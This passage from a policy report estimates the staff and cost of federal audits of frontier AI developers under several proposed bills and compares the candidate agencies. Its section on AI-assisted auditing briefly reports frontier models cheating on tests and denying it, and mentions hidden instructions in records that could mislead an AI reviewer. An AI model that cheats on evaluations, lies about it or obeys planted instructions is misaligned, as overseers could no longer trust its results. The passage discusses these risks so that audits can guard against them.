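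Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could collect the weights of every leading American model, which would give foreign spies a single target worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Testing on each developer's own computers would avoid this but let the developer see what the tests contain. An agency could use the developer's computers for most of its work and bring weights into a government facility only for classified tests. The Great American AI Act draft would have the Government Accountability Office review how well developers protect their weights, but it doesn't require the same review of government testers.

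Money may improve security more easily than speed. With the full $27 million, CAISI expected to publish 8 reports in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Six developers releasing four models each a year would produce 24 models, twice as many as the 12 reports, though CAISI may also run tests it doesn't publish.

Writing new tests takes up much of a tester's time, and an agency should expect to keep its test writers permanently. AISI's hardest hacking exercises went from unsolved to mostly solved in about a year, and once most models pass a test, it can't show which of them is more dangerous. This casts doubt on IFP's assumption that a set of tests could run for many years before it needed a major update, so that staff could later move to other work.

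### What other regulators spend on one company

The inspection regimes described earlier show roughly how much work an audit takes. The NRC's reduced program takes about 1,250 inspection hours a year at a nuclear site, or 31 weeks of work for one person. The FAA's special audit of one Boeing factory and one supplier in 2024 took about 210 person-weeks.

The accounting board collects about $306 million a year in fees and oversees 581 firms that do the audits it inspects, or roughly $530,000 per firm. CAISI's $10 million, divided among six leading AI developers, comes to about $1.7 million each. CAISI has more money per company, but it may also need more, because most of the accounting firms are small and CAISI, unlike the board, has to invent many of its own methods.

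Auditing one AI developer would take more than one person, because an audit needs specialists in hacking, biology, computer security and company management. By comparison, a savings bank supervisor in the 1980s might cover three banks.

### An illustrative staffing estimate

Suppose six developers are large enough to need full audits. Under direct review, government staff audit each company's security, records and management twice a year and test four new models from each. Under the FRONTIER Act's licensing system, private auditors (IVOs) licensed by Commerce do that work, and officials read their reports, watch their assessments, repeat the most important tests and inspect each IVO once a year. The number of IVOs, three, and the team sizes below are assumptions. A company audit takes 96 person-weeks, which is more than the NRC's yearly total for a nuclear site and less than half the time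 taken by the FAA's special audit.

| System | Task | Times a year | People | Weeks | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct review | Audit a company | 12 | 12 | 8 | 1,152 |
| Direct review | Test a new model | 24 | 8 | 4 | 768 |
| Licensed auditors | Study an IVO's report and evidence | 12 | 3 | 2 | 72 |
| Licensed auditors | Observe an IVO's assessment | 12 | 2 | 8 | 192 |
| Licensed auditors | Repeat the most important tests | 12 | 4 | 3 | 144 |
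| Licensed auditors | Inspect an IVO | 3 | 6 | 6 | 108 |

Direct review takes 1,920 person-weeks a year and licensing takes 516. If each person spends 40 weeks a year on this work, after leave and training, the government needs 48 people for direct review and 13 for licensing.

Someone also has to write the tests. IFP's budget for developing tests and standards is 1.8 times its budget for running tests and monitoring AI. The 768 person-weeks of model testing equal about 19 full-time testers, so the same ratio gives about 35 test writers. Licensing doesn't reduce that number if Commerce wants its own tests, because writing a test takes the same time whether officials run it 12 times or 24. Commerce could do without the 35 posts by relying on the IVOs' tests and not repeating them, but it would then be unlikely to notice if an IVO's methods were poor.

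IFP found that comparable organizations have one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, and the estimate assumes one for every eight. It also uses IFP's figure of $350,000 a year per employee, which includes benefits and other running costs, and adds IFP's allowances for further overhead, contracts and computing. NIST's own request is more expensive, at $16 million for the equivalent of 25 full-time workers, or about $640,000 each.

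| | Direct review | Licensed auditors, with government tests | Licensed auditors, without government tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors and testers | 48 | 13 | 9 |
| Test writers | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Support staff | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Total staff | 93 | 54 | 10 |
| Yearly cost at IFP's rates | $42 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| Yearly cost at NIST's rates | $60 million | $35 million | $6 million |

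These totals leave out lawyers, secure buildings, emergency cases and the yearly compliance audits of smaller developers. They also depend heavily on the size of each audit and how often developers release models. If each company audit were as large as the FAA's special audit of Boeing, direct review would need about 132 people and cost $60 million at IFP's rates. If audits stayed the size assumed in the totals but each developer released a new model every month, direct review would need about 136 people.

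Even so, the estimated costs are small by federal standards. The $100 million a year in the draft Great American AI Act would cover any of these versions. The president's $27 million request would nearly cover the middle one, but only if CAISI gave up most of its other duties.

Developers could easily afford user fees to fund direct review, which would cost $7 million to $10 million a year for each of six companies. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the fee would add at most 0.3 percent to that spending. The bill's fees may cover only registration, but Congress could change that with a short amendment. The agency would still depend on a few companies for money, as Washington Mutual's regulator did, unless the law set the amount in advance and made every developer pay.

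Licensing saves the government money mainly by moving the work to the IVOs. They would need about as many auditors as the government would have needed and would recruit them from the same small group of specialists. They could pay higher salaries and pass the cost to their clients. But if they hired CAISI's best testers, Commerce would have fewer people able to judge the IVOs' work.

### Using AI to do the auditing

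AI systems could reduce the number of staff an auditor needs. According to IFP, evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a task honestly, found a shortcut or failed because the question was faulty. A developer's internal agents may produce far more text than any team could read. An AI system can search all of it and pass suspicious passages to a person.

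In the estimate above, halving the time spent on model tests would reduce the staff needed for direct review from 93 to 82. If AI tools also halved the work of writing tests, the total would fall to about 62. Most of the remaining work would be company audits, where AI may save less time because they rely more on interviews and on judging whether managers take warnings seriously.

The objection is that auditors would rely on the kind of system they are supposed to check. AISI has caught frontier models cheating on its tests and denying it. A model that reads the records of another model from the same developer may share that model's blind spots. Text in the records could also mislead the model reading them, for instance through hidden instructions to ignore a passage. Most of the best models also belong to the companies being audited.

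These problems are a reason to limit the use of AI auditors, but banning them would leave most of the records unread. An agency could give the same files to models from competing developers, have people read a random sample, and plant known faults to see how many the AI tools find. A person should make every finding that could lead to a fine or an emergency order, since a court will expect an official to explain the evidence.

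### The candidates compared

No candidate agency has both the legal powers in the leading proposals and a staff trained to use them. For each agency, the table shows the six parts of an audit power under the main proposal and the resources the agency would start with. For a new agency, it uses ControlAI's plan. Health and Human Services has no comparable bill, so its column describes a supporting role suited to its existing expertise.

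| | Commerce (FRONTIER Act) | Energy (S. 2938) | Health and Human Services | NSA (Secure AI Development Act) | New agency (ControlAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | IVOs see records, systems and staff; Commerce gets their reports and evidence | Code, training data and weights, on request | No right to examine frontier developers | Model and weights | For Congress to define |
| Standard | The developer's framework, minimum federal requirements, and benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | Tests for "adverse AI incidents", with no passing score | Could help write biological tests | Tests from a new board at NIST | Binding safety standards set by the agency |
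| Who does the work | Licensed private auditors | Department staff, with outside assessors where feasible | Health scientists advising another agency | NSA's AI Security Center | Agency staff, starting with CAISI's |
| How often | At least every six months | No set schedule; can begin before training | When another agency asks | At least 21 days before release | For Congress to define |
| Who sees the report | Commerce, and the public in redacted form | The developer; no public report required | The agency that asked | The developer gets voluntary guidance | For Congress to define |
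| Consequence | Fines and emergency orders, but no automatic penalty for weak repairs | Fines for refusing to take part; no power to block a release over a bad result | None | Fines for avoiding review; no power to block a release over a bad result | Enforcement of its standards |
| Means at the start | CAISI's $10 million a year; no new money in the bill | More than 40,000 laboratory staff, mostly in other work | Biologists and inspectors, with too few drug investigators | Classified | CAISI's staff and budget |
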